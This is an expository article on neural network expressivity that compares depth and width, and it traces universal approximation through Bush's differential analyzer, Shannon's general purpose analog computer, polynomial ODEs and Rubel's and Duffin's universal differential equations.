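# Depth versus width in neural network expressivity: what repeated simple operations can compute

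## What depth, width and expressivity mean

An artificial neural network is a function built from many copies of one simple calculation, called units. It takes in numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, passes them through a series of layers, and outputs other numbers, such as a score for each kind of object the image might show. The network's adjustable constants, called weights, determine which function it computes, and training searches for good values for them. The expressivity of a network design is the range of functions it can compute with some choice of weights, together with how large the network must be to compute them. Much of the theory of expressivity asks whether a given number of units is more expressive when arranged side by side in one layer or one after another in many layers.

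### Units, layers and how to count them

The basic piece is the unit, or neuron. It takes a list of inputs $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function $\sigma$, the activation function, to the total:

$$x \mapsto \sigma(w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_d x_d + b).$$

A layer is a group of units that all receive the same inputs. In a feedforward network, each layer takes the outputs of the layer before it as its inputs, and the output layer usually computes a weighted sum with no activation function. The layers between the input and the output layer are called hidden layers.

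Three activation functions come up often. The threshold function outputs 1 when its input is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-t})$, is a smooth version of the same step. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is $\max(0, t)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Petersen and Zech (2025), in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, say the ReLU is among the most popular choices in practice, partly because evaluating it takes little computation.

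Depth adds expressivity only through the nonlinear activations between layers. Without an activation, two consecutive layers compute $W_2(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$, which equals $(W_2 W_1)x + (W_2 b_1 + b_2)$, a single layer. Zhao (2026) gives this calculation in the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* and notes that it repeats through all the layers. A hundred purely linear layers can therefore compute only what one layer can.

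Width is the largest number of units in any hidden layer. Depth is the number of hidden layers plus one for the output layer, so "depth 2" here means a single hidden layer. Papers count layers differently, so it is easy to misread a theorem by one layer. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, call a network with one hidden layer a 2-layer network, which matches the convention here. Petersen and Zech count only hidden layers, as do Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026) in the survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, so the same network has depth one under their convention. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, count the input, hidden and output layers, for a total of three.

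To compare a deep network with a wide one fairly, one needs a measure of cost, and the usual measure is the number of parameters (weights and biases together). In a fully connected network every unit reads every output of the previous layer. Two neighboring hidden layers of width $W$ then have $W^2$ weights and $W$ biases between them. A network of depth $L$ with $d$ inputs, one output and $W$ units in each hidden layer has

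$$(L-2)(W^2 + W) + (d+1)W + (W+1)$$

parameters, which for a deep network is roughly width squared times depth. With 10 inputs, width 100 and depth 10, the exact figure is 82,001. Doubling the depth raises it to 183,001, while doubling the width raises it to 324,001.

The rule of thumb fails at depth 2, where the first term vanishes and the number of parameters grows only in proportion to the width. The deep network above has 900 hidden units and 82,001 parameters. With the same number of parameters, a network with one hidden layer could have about 6,800 hidden units. Comparing networks with equal numbers of units can therefore look quite different from comparing networks with equal numbers of parameters, and "size" can mean either number. Mukherjee and Talukdar use it for the number of hidden units, while Petersen and Zech use it for the number of nonzero parameters, counting a weight once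 even if the network uses it in several places.

### One wide layer suffices, if it is wide enough

The classical result about expressivity is the universal approximation theorem. Take any continuous function $f$ on a bounded region such as the cube $[0,1]^d$, and any tolerance $\epsilon > 0$. Then there is a network with one hidden layer,

$$F(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j),$$

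that stays within $\epsilon$ of $f$ at every point of the region. Several people proved versions of this at about the same time. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved it for every continuous activation that tends to 0 on the far left and to 1 on the far right. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved it for every non-decreasing activation with those limits, including ones with jumps.

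Cybenko's proof is by contradiction and doesn't show how to choose the weights. For functions of one variable, though, there is an easy construction. It divides the interval $[0,1]$ into $m$ equal pieces and places a threshold unit at the start of each, which switches on when $x$ reaches that point. The unit's output weight is the change in $f$ since the start of the previous piece, or $f(0)$ for the first unit. The sum is a staircase with one step per unit. It equals $f$ at the left end of each piece and differs from it by at most $C/m$ within the piece. Here $C$ is the Lipschitz constant of $f$, the steepest rate at which the output can change with the input, defined as the smallest $C$ such that $|f(x) - f(y)| \le C|x - y|$ for all $x$ and $y$. Mukherjee and Talukdar conclude that $C/\epsilon$ units, rounded up, are enough for a tolerance of $\epsilon$. For $\sin(100x)$, whose Lipschitz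 constant is 100, a tolerance of 0.01 takes 10,000 units by this method.

Leshno and colleagues proved that, for continuous activations and a broad class with jumps, one hidden layer is universal if and only if the activation is not a polynomial. Polynomial activations fail because if $\sigma$ is a polynomial of degree $k$, every unit computes a polynomial of degree at most $k$, and so does every weighted sum of units, however many there are.

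The other half is less obvious. Suppose $\sigma$ is smooth. The difference between two units with almost equal weights, divided by the gap between those weights, approximates the derivative of $\sigma(wx + b)$ with respect to $w$. Repeating this $k$ times and setting $w = 0$ approximates $x^k$ times the $k$-th derivative of $\sigma$ at $b$. When $\sigma$ is not a polynomial, every $k$ has some bias $b$ at which that derivative is not zero. One hidden layer can therefore approximate every power of $x$, and hence every polynomial, and polynomials can approximate every continuous function on a bounded interval. A separate argument extends this to many variables and to activations that are not smooth. The output weights in this construction contain the gap raised to the power $-k$, so they become enormous as the gap shrinks. Cybenko stated explicitly that the theorem puts no limit on the size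 of the weights or on the number of units.

That last freedom is the theorem's main weakness as an explanation. Hornik and colleagues pointed out that their results do not address how many units a given accuracy requires. They inferred that any failure in applications must come from poor learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relation between input and target. Having too few hidden units could account for many failures. Cybenko suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

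The suspicion comes from how quickly constructions like the staircase grow with dimension. If $f$ changes little over a distance $\delta$, one can divide the cube into cells of side $\delta$ and store one value for each cell, but there are about $(1/\delta)^d$ cells. With $\delta = 0.1$, ten inputs require ten billion cells, and even a small image has hundreds of inputs.

One hidden layer can approximate some functions with far fewer units than the grid construction uses. Andrew Barron proved this in 1993 for functions whose high-frequency content is limited, in a sense he made precise with the Fourier transform. In the form that Mukherjee and Talukdar give, $m + 1$ sigmoidal units achieve an average squared error of at most $4r^2B^2/m$ on a ball of radius $r$, where $B$ measures the frequency content. The dimension does not appear in the exponent of $m$, although $B$ may grow with it. Eldan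 and Shamir give a different function for which a network with one hidden layer needs exponentially many units in the dimension, while a network with two hidden layers needs only a modest number.

### What counts as computing a function

Results about expressivity differ in how they measure error. The universal approximation theorem above bounds the worst-case error, the largest gap between $F$ and $f$ in the region. Barron's bound limits the average squared error, the mean of $(F(x) - f(x))^2$ when $x$ comes from some probability distribution.

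Worst-case error and average squared error can differ greatly. For example, two ReLU units can approximate the function that jumps from 0 to 1 at $x = 1/2$ by a ramp of width $h$ centered on the jump. The ramp's worst-case error is $1/2$ however narrow it is. No continuous function can do better, because its values just left and just right of the jump are nearly equal, while the target's values differ by 1. But the ramp's average squared error over $[0,1]$ is $h/12$, which is less than $0.0001$ when $h = 0.001$.

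A bound on worst-case error is stronger than a bound on average error when the goal is to prove that a network exists. To prove that no network of some size is accurate enough, the average version is stronger, because an average squared error of at least $c$ implies an error of at least $\sqrt{c}$ somewhere. Eldan and Shamir state their impossibility result for average squared error, which is partly why it is hard to dismiss as an artifact of a few strange inputs.

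Approximating a function is also different from computing it exactly. A ReLU network's graph is made of straight pieces, so it can come as close as we like to $x^2$ but cannot equal it on any interval. Approximation is usually enough for real-valued functions. When the inputs are discrete, it is natural to require exact computation, and the standard model is the threshold circuit, a layered network with bits as inputs and threshold units throughout, including at the output.

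Such units can compute parity, which is 1 when an odd number of the $d$ input bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. Eldan and Shamir describe a solution with a single hidden layer of about $d$ units. The $i$-th hidden unit outputs 1 when at least $i$ of the bits are 1, and the output layer adds the hidden units with alternating signs, $+1, -1, +1, \dots$, so the sum is 1 when the count is odd and 0 when it is even. In contrast, circuits of bounded depth made from AND, OR and NOT gates cannot compute parity unless their size grows faster than any polynomial in $d$. Whether a task needs depth therefore depends on the kind of unit, and applying a result about one kind to another takes a separate argument.

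Finally, the existence of good weights does not show that training will find them. Zhao separates approximation (whether good weights exist) from optimization (whether training reaches them) and generalization (whether the trained network does well on data it has not seen). Petersen and Zech note that the quantity training minimizes is typically not convex, so gradient descent is not guaranteed in general to reach the best weights. A proof that good weights exist may therefore be useless in practice if no known procedure finds them, while a proof that none exist also applies to training, because no algorithm can find weights that do not exist.

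### Adding and composing

Width and depth correspond to two ways of combining simple functions. A hidden layer computes several functions of the same input and adds them. Successive layers compose functions, each one acting on the output of the one before.

The difference is easiest to see with an activation that squares its input. In a network of width 1, the first layer turns $x$ into $x^2$, the second turns that into $x^4$, the third into $x^8$, and the fourth into $x^{16}$. Multiplying by $x$ repeatedly would take fifteen multiplications to reach $x^{16}$, compared with four squarings. Thirty squarings produce a polynomial of degree $2^{30}$, which is more than one billion.

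In a layer of squaring units, each unit computes $(w_j x + b_j)^2$, and any weighted sum of these is a polynomial of degree at most 2, however many units the layer has. This is the short half of the argument by Leshno and colleagues. Each further layer can at most double the degree, so computing $x^{16}$ exactly requires four hidden layers of squaring units at any width.

A pair of squaring units can carry a number unchanged to the next layer, because $x = \frac{1}{4}\left((x+1)^2 - (x-1)^2\right)$. A pair can also multiply two numbers, because $xy = \frac{1}{4}\left((x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right)$. With enough layers, squaring networks can therefore build every polynomial and so approximate every continuous function on a bounded region, a universality that comes entirely from growing depth.

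The example favors depth in two ways. First, it uses squaring, a kind of activation that the classical theorem excludes. With threshold units, a single layer can approximate $x^{16}$ on $[0,1]$. The Lipschitz constant there is 16, so the staircase reaches an accuracy of 0.01 with 1,600 units. Second, $x^{16}$ is itself made by repeated squaring. A general polynomial of degree 16 has 17 free coefficients, whereas a chain of four squaring units with adjustable weights and biases has only 10 parameters, so the narrow chain misses almost all such polynomials. Composition can produce some very complicated functions with few units, but this doesn't show that those functions are useful.

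Besides width and depth, a model can get its expressivity from its activations, as Hanson and Raginsky (2025) point out in *Expressivity of Quadratic Neural ODEs*. With a sufficiently intricate activation, a network of fixed size can reach any accuracy. The classical theorem uses an ordinary activation and reaches the desired accuracy by increasing the width. Hanson and Raginsky study the remaining case, where the model applies many operations in sequence and each is as simple as possible.

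Depth, width and elaborate activations can each yield universal approximation, so we have to compare them by how large a network each one needs. There is some reason to expect depth to have an advantage over width. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Width is Less Important than Depth in ReLU Neural Networks*, show that narrow deep networks can imitate wide ones with a modest number of extra parameters, but that wide shallow networks cannot always imitate deep ones with a similarly modest increase. This raises the question of what depth supplies that width and elaborate activations do not.

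## The differential analyzer: functions built from integrators and adders

Long before deep networks existed, engineers built complicated functions from a few repeated operations. In the 1930s they solved differential equations, which relate a quantity to its own rate of change, on a mechanical computer called the differential analyzer. They made it draw exponentials and sines by connecting integrators, which accumulate a changing quantity, in loops, so the machine needed no dedicated part for either function.

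### The parts of the machine

*The Differential Analyzer. A New Machine for Solving Differential Equations*, published by the engineer Vannevar Bush in 1931, describes the version that his department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had just put into service. Eighteen shafts ran the length of the machine. The angle a shaft had turned represented one quantity in the problem, such as time or speed. Gears linked these shafts to the working units on either side, including six integrators.

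An integrator consists of a flat disc and a small wheel that stands on the disc's surface. A screw slides the disc sideways, which changes the distance $w$ between the wheel and the disc's center. At the center, the wheel stays still while the disc spins beneath it. Farther out, the surface moves faster and so does the wheel. When the disc turns through a small angle $dv$, the wheel turns through an angle proportional to $w\,dv$. Apart from a constant factor, its total rotation is therefore

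$$u = \int w\,dv.$$

The factor depends only on the geometry. In a later machine, according to its *Operating Manual for Synchro Operated Differential Analyser*, each turn of the screw moved the disc 0.025 inches and the wheel's radius was 1.75 inches, which gives a factor of 1/70. The angle $v$ can represent time or any other quantity in the machine, including the output of another integrator.

The adder was a differential gear connecting three shafts, so that one shaft's rotation was the sum of the other two. Ordinary gears multiplied a quantity by a constant. The machine also had four input tables, where a person turned a crank to keep a pointer on a plotted curve. An input table could supply any function that someone could plot, so the machine relied on operators for some of its functions, though not for those generated by loops of integrators.

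William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had suggested connecting integrators in this way in 1876, but the wheel grips the disc only by friction and slips if it has to drive other machinery. Bush found that any load on the wheel caused some error. His machine therefore used torque amplifiers, in which cords wrapped around motor-driven drums amplified a force about 10,000 times. In forty test runs of one integrator, the average error was 0.03 percent and the worst was 0.12 percent. Bush gave the precision of individual units as about one part in a thousand. Connecting the machine for a new problem took a few hours, and each solution then took about ten minutes. *Vannevar Bush and the Differential Analyzer* (Owens, 1986) describes the machine's 1942 successor, which weighed almost a hundred tons, as the most important computer in the United States at the end of the war.

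### A falling body, step by step

Bush's first example is a body thrown straight up, with air resistance proportional to its speed. If $x$ is its height, the equation is

$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} + k\frac{dx}{dt} + g = 0,$$

where $k$ sets the strength of the resistance and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Integrating once gives a form that suits the machine:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\int\left(k\frac{dx}{dt} + g\right)dt.$$

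The setup begins by assigning a shaft to the velocity $dx/dt$, although its motion is not yet known. A pair of gears with ratio $k$ connects it to a second shaft, which carries $k\,dx/dt$. An adder combines this with the constant $g$ and drives a third shaft with the sum. The third shaft sets the position of one integrator's disc, while the time shaft turns the disc. The integrator's output is the integral in the equation, and a reversing gear supplies the minus sign. Connecting the reversed output to the velocity shaft closes the loop. A second integrator integrates the velocity to give the height.

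Next come the initial conditions. For a launch at velocity $V$, the operator displaces the disc of the height integrator by $V$ and that of the velocity integrator by $kV + g$. With $V = 20$ meters per second, $k = 0.1$ per second and $g = 9.8$ meters per second squared, the second setting is 11.8, which is the body's deceleration at launch. A motor then turns the time shaft, and every other shaft has to move in the way the equation requires. Two pencils plot the height and the velocity against time. The velocity curve is

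$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \left(V + \frac{g}{k}\right)e^{-kt} - \frac{g}{k},$$

which contains an exponential that no single part of the machine computes.

Bush then let gravity vary with height and made the resistance a complicated function of speed. The resulting equation may have no solution in terms of familiar functions, but the machine can solve it with the same loop, using only two input tables and two people to turn the cranks.

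### Richer functions from more connections

The exponential on its own takes a single integrator. In the circuit Graça (2004) gives in *Some recent developments on Shannon's General Purpose Analog Computer*, the integrator integrates its own output, so $y = 1 + \int_0^t y\,ds$ and $y = e^t$.

Two integrators in a loop, with one change of sign, produce the sine and cosine. The first integrates $z$ to get $y$, and the second integrates $-y$ to get $z$. If $y$ starts at 0 and $z$ starts at 1, then $y = \sin t$ and $z = \cos t$. Bush used this kind of loop to test his machine, because plotting one output against the other should draw a circle. Slack in the gears turned the circle into a spiral whose radius changed by about 1 percent per cycle. After he added a device to cancel the slack, a second circle drawn an hour after the first differed from it by only about 1 percent. The loop keeps repeating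 the same operations, so an error that is negligible in one cycle can become serious after many.

Multiplication follows from the product rule of calculus. If $u$ and $v$ are quantities on two shafts, then

$$uv = \int u\,dv + \int v\,du,$$

apart from the starting value of the product. Two integrators and an adder are enough, provided each integrator can use the other quantity, rather than time, to turn its disc.

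The 1931 machine nevertheless had separate multipliers, partly because integrators were scarce. An operator worked each multiplier by keeping a pivoting bar lined up with a moving pointer. Bush showed two ways to set up Legendre's equation, a standard equation of physics. The first used all six integrators, some of them only to multiply. The second rearranged the equation to use three integrators and one multiplier, and it avoided dividing by a number that approaches zero. The number of units a function needs can therefore depend heavily on how one arranges the calculation.

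Chaining integrators can produce very fast growth. Suppose the first generates $y_1 = e^t$. A second can integrate its own output with respect to $y_1$ instead of $t$, so that $dy_2 = y_2\,dy_1$, and with the right starting value it generates $y_2 = e^{e^t}$. A third, integrating its own output with respect to $y_2$, can generate $e^{e^{e^t}}$. At $t = 1$ the three outputs are about 2.7, 15 and 3.8 million. Each integrator adds another exponential, much as each layer of squaring units doubles the degree of a polynomial.

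### Shannon's model and its equations

Claude Shannon, who had operated the machine as a student at MIT, published a mathematical model of it in 1941, called the general purpose analog computer (GPAC). A GPAC is a finite circuit of units that produce constants, add, multiply and integrate, and its wires may form loops. It has no input tables, so it must build every function from the basic units. A function is generable if some circuit, with some initial settings, has a wire that carries the function's value at every time $t$.

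In the modern form of the model, the generable functions are exactly the components of solutions of polynomial ordinary differential equations (polynomial ODEs). These are systems

$$y_1' = p_1(y_1,\dots,y_n),\quad \dots,\quad y_n' = p_n(y_1,\dots,y_n),$$

where each $p_i$ is a polynomial and the prime denotes the rate of change. One direction is easy to see. A polynomial needs only constants, additions and multiplications, so a circuit can compute each $p_i$ from the current values and pass it to an integrator, whose output is $y_i$. The number of state variables $y_1, \dots, y_n$ is the equation's width.

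Many familiar functions need only one or two state variables:

| Function | Polynomial ODE | Starting values at $t=0$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $e^t$ | $y' = y$ | $y = 1$ |
| sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-t})$ | $y' = y(1-y)$ | $y = 1/2$ |
| $\sin t$ and $\cos t$ | $y' = z,\ z' = -y$ | $y = 0,\ z = 1$ |
| $e^{e^t}$ | $y' = yz,\ z' = z$ | $y = e,\ z = 1$ |

The sigmoid is therefore generable, but the ReLU is not generable on any interval around 0, where it has a corner. Solutions of polynomial ODEs are analytic, meaning that near each point they equal a convergent power series, and such a series cannot have a corner.

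Shannon's own theorem used a closely related description. He argued that a function is generable if and only if it is differentially algebraic, meaning that some nonzero polynomial $P$ satisfies

$$P(t, y, y', \dots, y^{(n)}) = 0$$

throughout the interval. His proof was incomplete, and repairing it took several decades. Pour-El (1974), in *Abstract computability and its relation to the general purpose analog computer*, replaced the circuits with a definition in terms of systems of differential equations and proved a version of the equivalence for those. Lipshitz and Rubel (1987), in *A differentially algebraic replacement theorem, and analog computability*, then corrected a proof in her paper. A gap still remained between her equations and Shannon's circuits, as Graça and Costa (2003), in *Analog Computers and Recursive Functions Over the Reals*, pointed out: she had not shown that every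 circuit leads to a system with a unique solution.

In fact some circuits don't. If an adder adds 1 to its own output, that output has to satisfy $x = x + 1$, which is impossible. Graça and Costa also give a subtler example, a circuit with one integrator and the equation

$$y(t) = 1 + \int_0^t (y+s)\,d(y+s).$$

Differentiating and solving for the rate of change gives $y' = (y+t)/(1-y-t)$. The denominator is zero at the start, where $t = 0$ and $y = 1$. The equation has two solutions for negative $t$ and no real solution for positive $t$, so no physical machine could implement the circuit.

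The trouble comes from an integrator whose output helps to turn its own disc. Graça and Costa allowed a quantity to feed back into what an integrator integrates, as in the exponential circuit, but they required that the integrators can be numbered so that only the external input and earlier integrators turn each one's disc. They also banned loops made of adders alone. The first integrator's rate of change is then a polynomial in the outputs and the input. Substituting it into the second gives another polynomial, and so on down the list, with no division. The outputs exist and are unique until one of them grows without bound, and they satisfy a polynomial ODE.

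Shannon's description follows from a counting argument. With $n$ integrators, the machine's state consists of $n+1$ quantities: $t$ and the $n$ integrator outputs. Differentiating a polynomial ODE repeatedly shows that $y$ and all its derivatives are polynomials in these quantities. The list $t, y, y', \dots, y^{(n)}$ has $n+2$ members, and any $n+2$ polynomials in $n+1$ quantities satisfy some polynomial relation, so every generable function is differentially algebraic. Conversely, a differentially algebraic function is guaranteed to be generable only on some smaller interval.

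### The gamma function and converging computations

This theorem rules out some well-known functions. The gamma function,

$$\Gamma(x) = \int_0^\infty s^{x-1}e^{-s}\,ds,$$

extends the factorial to numbers between the integers, with $\Gamma(n+1) = n!$. Otto Hölder proved in 1887 that it satisfies no algebraic differential equation, a result that Alexander Ostrowski recounts at the start of a 1920 paper translated by Hansen, Stone and Wolfson (2022), in *Ostrowski's "On Dirichlet Series and Algebraic Differential Equations"*. No GPAC can generate it, however many integrators the circuit has. The limit concerns exact generation, since solutions of a single fixed polynomial ODE can approximate every continuous function.

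A digital computer can calculate $\Gamma(x)$ to any accuracy, so for a long time the GPAC looked weaker. Graça showed that the difference came from when each machine had to produce its answer. Under Shannon's definition, the GPAC's output must equal $f(t)$ at time $t$, but each value of the gamma function is itself an integral over an infinite range. A digital computer can work for a while after receiving $x$. Graça allowed the GPAC to do the same by putting $x$ into the initial settings and letting the output converge to $\Gamma(x)$ over time.

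His construction splits the integral at $s = 1$ and substitutes $1/s$ for $s$ in the first part, so that both parts run from 1 to infinity:

$$\Gamma(x) = \int_1^\infty \left(s^{-x-1}e^{-1/s} + s^{x-1}e^{-s}\right)ds.$$

A GPAC can generate the expression in brackets as $s$ increases, and one more integrator accumulates it. Another output gives an upper bound on the remaining error,

$$\frac{t^{-x}}{x} + \frac{(x+2)^{x+2}}{t},$$

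so one can tell when the answer is accurate enough. The bound is very cautious. For $x = 5$, where the correct answer is 24, the actual error at $t = 20$ is about 0.0004, but the bound doesn't fall below 0.01 until $t$ passes 82 million.

The same change of rules makes the GPAC as powerful as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (Bournez and Pouly, 2018) states the theorem for a function $f$ on an interval $[a,b]$. A Turing machine can compute $f$ to any requested accuracy if and only if some polynomial ODE with rational coefficients, started from $x$, has one component that converges to $f(x)$ and another that bounds the error and tends to zero.

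### Measuring work by the length of a curve

That theorem puts no limit on how long the computation takes. To compare speeds, one needs a measure of work for differential equations, and elapsed time is the obvious candidate. It fails because one can easily speed up a differential equation. Bournez, Graça and Pouly (2018), in *Polynomial Time Corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations*, start with any equation $y' = f(y)$ and add a variable $z$:

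$$y' = f(y)\,z, \qquad z' = z.$$

If $z$ starts at 1, then $z = e^t$, and $y$ passes through the same values as before but exponentially faster. At time 10, the new system reaches the state the old one reached at time $e^{10} - 1$, or about 22,025. A similar trick with the tangent function fits an infinitely long computation into a finite time, so every computation could be made to take almost no time.

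Bournez and colleagues measure the length of the solution curve instead. As time passes, the point $y(t) = (y_1(t), \dots, y_n(t))$ traces a curve through $n$-dimensional space, and the length of the curve up to time $T$ is

$$\int_0^T \|y'(t)\|\,dt,$$

where $\|y'(t)\|$ is the speed of the point. Moving along the same curve twice as fast takes half as long but covers the same distance. The extra variable doesn't help either, because it counts as part of the curve. In the example, $z$ alone travels a distance of $e^t - 1$, which is exactly the amount of time the original system would have needed.

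By this measure, analog and digital computers can solve the same problems efficiently. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the length of the input. Bournez and colleagues proved that a problem is in P if and only if a polynomial ODE can solve it with a curve of polynomial length. The input determines the curve's starting point. For example, they encode the binary word 101 as the number $1/3 + 0/9 + 1/27 = 10/27$, together with the word's length, 3. Once the curve is long enough, its first component must stay at or above 1 if the answer is yes and at or below $-1$ if it is no. The length must also grow at least as fast as time, which excludes systems that slow almost to a stop.

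One direction of the proof shows that short curves mean fast digital computation. A numerical solver follows the curve in steps, and its work grows only polynomially with the curve's length and the accuracy required. The other direction shows that a polynomial ODE can simulate a Turing machine. Real numbers encode the tape's contents, and the equation repeatedly applies a smooth version of the machine's single-step rule. Bournez, Graça and Pouly (2016), in an earlier conference paper with the same title, note that the result extends to exponential time if the curve may have exponential length.

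Without the restriction to polynomials, a short curve would no longer guarantee an easy computation. More general differential equations can be much harder to solve, even when their right-hand sides have a bounded Lipschitz constant.

For a given problem, one polynomial ODE of fixed width handles inputs of every length, and longer inputs only need longer curves. Curve length therefore corresponds to depth, because it limits how many steps a solver must take in sequence. A fixed number of variables is enough because in the theorem they are exact real numbers, and a single real number can encode a tape of any length. Bush's shafts were accurate to about one part in a thousand, which in the encoding above is enough to distinguish binary words of only about six symbols.

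## Differential equations that can approximate every continuous function

The same differential equation can have many different solutions. Rubel (1981), in *A universal differential equation*, proved that the solutions of one particular equation come arbitrarily close to every continuous function. The equation has the form

$$P(y', y'', y''', y'''') = 0,$$

where $P$ is a fixed polynomial with integer coefficients. Choose any continuous function $\varphi$ on the whole real line and any tolerance $\epsilon(t)$, which must be positive and continuous but may shrink toward zero as $t$ grows. The equation then has a smooth solution $y$ with $|y(t) - \varphi(t)| < \epsilon(t)$ at every $t$. Mathematicians call an equation with this property a universal differential equation.

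In machine learning, "universal differential equation" usually means a differential equation that contains a trainable approximator, such as a neural network, in place of terms that a scientist doesn't know. Rackauckas, Ma and colleagues (2020) use the term this way in *Universal Differential Equations for Scientific Machine Learning*. In one of their examples, the scientist knows how fast the prey reproduce and assumes that predators die at a constant rate per head, and a network learns how the two species affect each other. Training changes the equation itself, whereas Rubel's equation is fixed and its different solutions approximate different functions.

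### A smooth step and its copies

Rubel's proof uses a smooth version of the staircase that threshold units produce. It starts from a bump,

$$g(t) = e^{-1/(1-t^2)} \ \text{ for } -1 < t < 1, \qquad g(t) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Every derivative of $g$ is zero at $t = \pm 1$, so the bump joins the flat line on either side without a jump in any derivative. Its integral $f(t) = \int_{-1}^t g(u)\,du$ is a smooth step that is 0 up to $t = -1$, rises to about 0.44 at $t = 1$, and stays there.

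Rubel needed an equation that holds for every stretched and shifted copy of this step, $y(t) = \gamma f(\alpha t + \beta) + \delta$, whatever the four constants are. We can find one by eliminating the constants. Differentiating removes $\delta$, and dividing $y''$ by $y'$ removes $\gamma$. With $s = \alpha t + \beta$, the ratio inside the bump is

$$r = \frac{y''}{y'} = \frac{-2\alpha s}{(1-s^2)^2}.$$

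The three quantities $r$, $r'$ and $r''$ depend on only two unknowns, $\alpha$ and $s$, so some polynomial relation connects them. Since $r''$ contains $y''''$, the relation is a fourth-order equation. Clearing the denominators gives Rubel's equation, as in MathWorld's *Universal Differential Equation*:

$$\begin{aligned} &3y'^4y''y''''^2 - 4y'^4y'''^2y'''' + 6y'^3y''^2y'''y'''' + 24y'^2y''^4y'''' \\ &\quad - 12y'^3y''y'''^3 - 29y'^2y''^3y'''^2 + 12y''^7 = 0. \end{aligned}$$

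Some later papers misprint the first term. In the correct version, every term has seven factors and fourteen primes, so stretching $y$ or $t$ multiplies every term by the same amount.

On a flat stretch every derivative is zero and the equation reduces to $0 = 0$, so steps still satisfy it when we glue them together, with or without flat stretches between them. To approximate $\varphi$, we divide the line into intervals so short that $\varphi$ varies by less than the tolerance within each. In each interval, we place a step from the value of $\varphi$ at the left end to its value at the right end. The solution stays between those two values, so it is always within the tolerance of $\varphi$. For $\sin t$ and a tolerance of 0.01, this takes just over 100 steps per unit of time.

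Richard Duffin found much shorter universal equations in the same year by using simpler bumps. One of them is $(1-t^2)^n$. Its $n$-th root is a quadratic polynomial, whose third derivative is zero, and the same is true of every stretched or shifted copy. Writing $y'$ for the bump and expanding $\left((y')^{1/n}\right)''' = 0$ gives

$$n^2\,(y')^2\,y'''' \;-\; 3n(n-1)\,y'\,y''\,y''' \;+\; (n-1)(2n-1)\,(y'')^3 = 0,$$

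which is Duffin's equation with the corrections that Briggs (2002), in *Another universal differential equation*, made to the original paper. It is universal for every $n > 3$. With $n = 4$ the coefficients are 16, $-36$ and 21.

The tradeoff is that Duffin's solutions have only $n$ continuous derivatives, while Rubel's have derivatives of every order. When $n = 4$, the fifth derivative jumps wherever a step meets a flat stretch.

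### Many solutions from the same start

The main objection to these equations is that they don't determine how a solution continues. Duffin's equation with $n = 4$ shows the problem clearly. To solve it with integrators, one would need a formula for the highest derivative:

$$y'''' = \frac{36\,y'''y''y' - 21\,y''^3}{16\,y'^2}.$$

On a flat stretch this becomes $0/0$. Suppose that at $t = 0$ a solution equals 3 and all its derivatives are zero. It may stay at 3 forever, climb to 5 after $t = 1$, or fall to $-40$ after $t = 2$. All three satisfy the equation and have the same starting values.

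Bournez and Pouly (2017), in *A Universal Ordinary Differential Equation*, point out that Rubel's equation never has a unique solution, even if we prescribe the values of $y$ and its derivatives at finitely many times, so whoever constructs the approximation has to choose the position and height of every step. A deterministic Turing machine, in contrast, has only one possible next state. Bournez and Pouly therefore compare Rubel's equation to an invariant, a condition that every run of a machine satisfies, rather than to the machine itself. Rubel knew of the problem and left open whether a universal equation could have a unique solution for each set of starting values.

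Hanson and Raginsky cite universal differential equations as an early case of expressivity through depth, and describe the equations' solutions as "finitely parametrized by the set of initial conditions". That description is not true of Rubel's or Duffin's equation, but it is true of the one Bournez and Pouly later constructed.

### Bounded intervals

On a bounded interval, uniqueness is easier to get. In 1986 Michael Boshernitzan found a family of functions with only four adjustable numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, that can approximate every continuous function on such an interval. Couturier and Jacquet (2016) give a formula for it, which we can split into two parts:

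$$h(t) = \frac{bd}{d^2 + (1-\cos bt)}, \qquad y(x) = c + \int_a^{a+x} h(t)\cos(e^t)\,dt.$$

When $d$ is small, $h(t)$ is close to zero except at sharp spikes spaced $2\pi/b$ apart. Integrating the spikes produces another staircase, and the factor $\cos(e^t)$ sets the height and direction of each step. For large $t$, $e^t$ changes so much from one spike to the next that suitable choices of $a$ and $b$ produce nearly any sequence of heights, so four numbers are enough and the steps don't have to be chosen separately.

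We can turn this formula into a polynomial ODE by adding state variables for the exponential, the sines and cosines, and the reciprocal of the denominator. With $b$, $d$ and $y$, the system has nine variables. A polynomial ODE of width nine is therefore universal on bounded intervals, and its starting values determine the solution.

Couturier and Jacquet built a universal equation with only three variables, of the form $y''' = F(y, y', y'')$. They took an infinite list of functions that includes a close approximation to every continuous function on the interval, and adjusted the functions so that the curves traced by $(y, y', y'')$ stay apart in three-dimensional space. They then defined $F$ separately around each curve. The equation is smooth and has unique solutions, but $F$ amounts to a lookup table of all the target functions, so its universality comes from a much more elaborate rule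 than that of a polynomial ODE.

### A universal polynomial ODE on the whole line

Bournez and Pouly answered Rubel's question for the whole real line. They proved that there is a fixed system $y' = p(y)$, where $p$ consists of polynomials with rational coefficients, with the following property. For every continuous function $f$ and every positive continuous tolerance $\epsilon$, one can choose starting values so that the system has a unique solution and

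$$|y_1(t) - f(t)| \le \epsilon(t) \quad \text{for all } t.$$

The solution is analytic, so it cannot be made of separate pieces glued together. The result also differs from the equivalence with Turing machines, because the output has to follow $f$ at every moment rather than only converge to the right answer eventually.

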